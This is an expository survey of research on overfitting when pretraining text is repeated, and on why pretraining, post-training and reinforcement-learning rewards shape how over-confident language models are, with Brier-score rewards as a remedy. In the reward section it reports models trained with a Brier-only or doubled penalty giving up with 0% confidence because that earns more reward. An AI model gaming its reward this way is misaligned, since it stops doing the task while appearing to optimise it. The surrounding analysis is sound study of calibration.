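Single-pass training needs a steady supply of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3%, while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Developers already repeat their best text, and specialised collections, such as mathematics or rare languages, can be very small.

With enough repetition, language models overfit much as image networks do. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of training. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones during training delayed the minimum to epoch 28 and lowered it to 3.841.

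Kim and colleagues tested whether weight decay could prevent this, using 200 million tokens of web text. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they also tuned weight decay, held-out loss fell with every increase in size. The best weight decay values were 8 to 32 times the customary 0.1.

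| Parameters | Parameters per token | Epochs | Learning rate | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 3 | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay rose with over-parameterisation, but the trend is somewhat weaker than it looks in the table, because the shrinkage per step also depends on the learning rate, which was lower for the two largest models. At the peak learning rate, weight decay shrank the weights by 0.24%, 0.48%, 0.32% and 0.32% per step for the four model sizes.

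The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to these results predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss. For very large ensembles, the best settings used more epochs and less weight decay, so each member overfitted more. Averaging many members apparently removes some of the errors that weight decay would otherwise have to prevent.

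### What strong weight decay costs

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured both the benefit and the cost of strong weight decay. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest formula they fitted to the held-out loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\bigl(U(1+R)\bigr)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

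Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of repeats after the first pass. The first three terms are the loss due to the unpredictability of language itself, the model's limited size and limited training. The last term is the overfitting penalty. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained for six epochs on 250 million tokens, it is $P \times 5 \times 4 = 20P$. Three epochs on 500 million tokens take the same computation, but the penalty is only $4P$. More detailed versions of the formula fit better, and in the most detailed one the penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats.

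Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%, but it also raised the loss in single-pass training, whatever the amount of computation. Strong weight decay is therefore worthwhile only when a developer repeats the data enough. To test this, Lovelace and colleagues trained models with the size and number of epochs that their formula gave for each setting. The table gives the perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss per token) on held-out text, where lower is better.

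| Distinct tokens | Computation (operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The third row slightly overstates the benefit of strong weight decay. For weak weight decay, the formula's recommended model had 3 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest model used to fit the formula. It did worse than a smaller model trained with half the computation. Compared with that smaller model, strong weight decay still lowered perplexity by about 2.6.

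Dropout can also help when text is repeated. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. With a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, it overfitted and averaged 46.8% on six language tests. A weight decay of 0.5 raised the average to 50.0%. A dropout rate of 10% in the fully connected layers raised it to 51.3%, but a rate of 50% was too high. Dropout at 10% had harmed BERT when it was trained for a single pass over its data, so the value of dropout depends on how often the model sees the same text.

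### The comparison with diffusion models

Diffusion language models learn to restore text with a random share of its tokens hidden, whereas ordinary language models predict tokens from left to right. Several studies had found that diffusion models overfit repeated text much less than ordinary ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that most of this advantage came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. They trained both kinds on 100 million tokens, and the table gives the held-out loss for models with 257 million parameters.

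| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the small difference in the last row does not show that it was worse. Random masking may still have some benefit of its own. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on masked text as well as the original, the loss of their largest model fell from 3.347 to 3.317, even with strong weight decay. They estimate that masking helped about as much as 1.3 times as much distinct text would have.

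Diffusion language models also overfit if training continues for long enough. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that held-out loss falls and then rises as the number of epochs increases. Weight decay helped little in single-epoch training but was useful in long runs on repeated data.

These studies are strong evidence that weight decay can control overfitting in large networks. The usual setting was far too weak for repeated text. But the studies measured success mainly by loss on held-out text from the same source, and they did not add wrong labels or spurious cues. If a false statement is common on the web, it will be common in the held-out text too, and a model that predicts it well will have a lower loss.

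Held-out loss also reflects both mistakes and over-confidence. In Gao and colleagues' run with default settings, the loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, while test scores began to fall only after about 84. As in Guo and colleagues' image networks, the probabilities may have got worse before the answers did. Weight decay and dropout raised the scores, so regularisation improved the answers as well.

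### Why pretraining favours calibrated probabilities

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of the top answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1 changes the average loss on whether the top answer is right to

$$L(\tau) = -0.6\,\tau + \ln(0.3 + 0.7\,e^{\tau}) + \text{constant}$$

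The slope at $\tau = 0$ is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, which is the calibration gap. A negative $\tau$ therefore lowers the loss, which is lowest when the probability is 60%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar argument to explain why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. If the model is flexible enough to make a simple confidence adjustment that would lower the loss, training should already have made it.

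The argument holds for the test loss only if the model trains on fresh data. If a model has memorised its training answers, its accuracy on them is 100%, and the same slope pushes its confidence towards 100%. Single-pass training avoids this.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single tokens to whole answers. They prove that a model's confidence in its answers is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower the test loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments. Their argument also requires that the model can predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer.

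The study measured confidence by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The study included more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and model size made little difference.

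Pretrained models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The theory allows for this, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. These models were under-confident. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave a different one.

### What post-training changes

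Post-trained models were often over-confident in the same experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a third version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on the multiple-choice test MMLU. It also tests the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which marks who wrote each message. The table gives the ECE, which here is calculated from the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one.

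| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. The chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. The larger model in each family was better calibrated after post-training, contrary to the familiar argument that larger models are worse calibrated. This may be partly because the larger models were more accurate, which leaves less room for over-confidence.

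Models also gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Confidence was 15.8 points higher for the assistant's answers when measured by the probability of the word "true", and 26.8 points higher when the model chose from phrases such as "very high". The question and answer were identical, so memorisation of particular answers is an unlikely explanation. More probably, post-training taught the models to treat the assistant's messages as reliable.

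Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration. However, the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so any general reduction in confidence would have helped. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, where most of a good model's answers are right.

### Why a reward for correct answers does not favour doubt

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model gives answer A on 60% of attempts and answer B on 40%, and these are also the true chances that each is right. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answered A, the expected reward would be 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, whereas cross-entropy would be lowest with that probability at 60%. This over-confidence is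 not a form of overfitting, because it arises even with unlimited new questions and perfect answer keys.

When the model also states its confidence as a number, the reward ignores that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the result $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

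$$r = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of success. The next table gives the expected rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier | Brier only |
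|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. That is higher than the −0.24 for an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model was often justifiably uncertain. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

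| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

If nearly all of the ECE was over-confidence, the average stated confidence was about 93% before reinforcement learning and almost 100% after training with the correctness reward. The ECE on HotpotQA fell only because accuracy rose. With the Brier term, it fell to 3% with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, the ECE was 26% with the correctness reward and 10% with the Brier term.

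Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often a model repeats an answer, so the pretrained model's high stated confidence does not contradict their result. When a model writes "95% sure", it is predicting what people would write there, and that figure need not match how often the model is right.

The exact form of the reward matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed. The table gives its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

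| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of $2p^2 - p$. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so giving up with 0% confidence earns a higher reward. The model lost a larger share of its accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed it on another. Tan and colleagues found that the correctness-only reward generally led to the most over-confidence among the rewards that do not favour deliberate mistakes.

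Even a suitable reward may not fully correct the problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three models before this kind of training and found that they stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually produces. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating the confidence value $c_i$, the gradient for that value's logit is

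$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. A value that the model states 1% of the time therefore receives only a weak push, even if it is the right one.

Training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered its expected calibration error (ECE), but did not make its stated confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had found better separation, perhaps because they started from a model without post-training.

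Wang and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 60% of its attempts, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, and accuracy stayed about the same. The rewards still calibrate confidence to the answer key, so they don't correct for errors in the key.

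### How much of the over-confidence is overfitting

Overfitting is most plausible as a cause of over-confidence when developers fine-tune a model on example answers, because they may train on a small dataset several times with cross-entropy loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this kind of fine-tuning made several open models over-confident on MMLU, and that label smoothing reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. Label smoothing would help against overfitting, but the result does not prove that overfitting was the cause. The paper attributes the over-confidence to the difference between MMLU questions and the tuning data.

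A more direct test is to check whether confidence scores become less reliable as fine-tuning continues. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last epochs for 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. The scores became less reliable in 110 of them, just over half, and only two of these changes were statistically significant. Additional epochs sometimes had large effects, but not consistently in the direction expected from overfitting.

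The evidence that the training objective matters is much stronger. With the same starting model and the same questions, adding the Brier term reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 37% to 3%. Part of this improvement came from instructions to reason about uncertainty, but without that reasoning the ECE was still only 9%. Giving the same instructions to the model trained for correctness alone reduced its ECE only to 34%. The pretrained model's ECE on HotpotQA was already 53%, so the correctness reward did not create the over-confidence. It left the problem uncorrected because it did not depend on the stated confidence. Stronger weight decay might have limited the model's probabilities, but it would not have trained the model to state a lower confidence on questions it was likely to get wrong.
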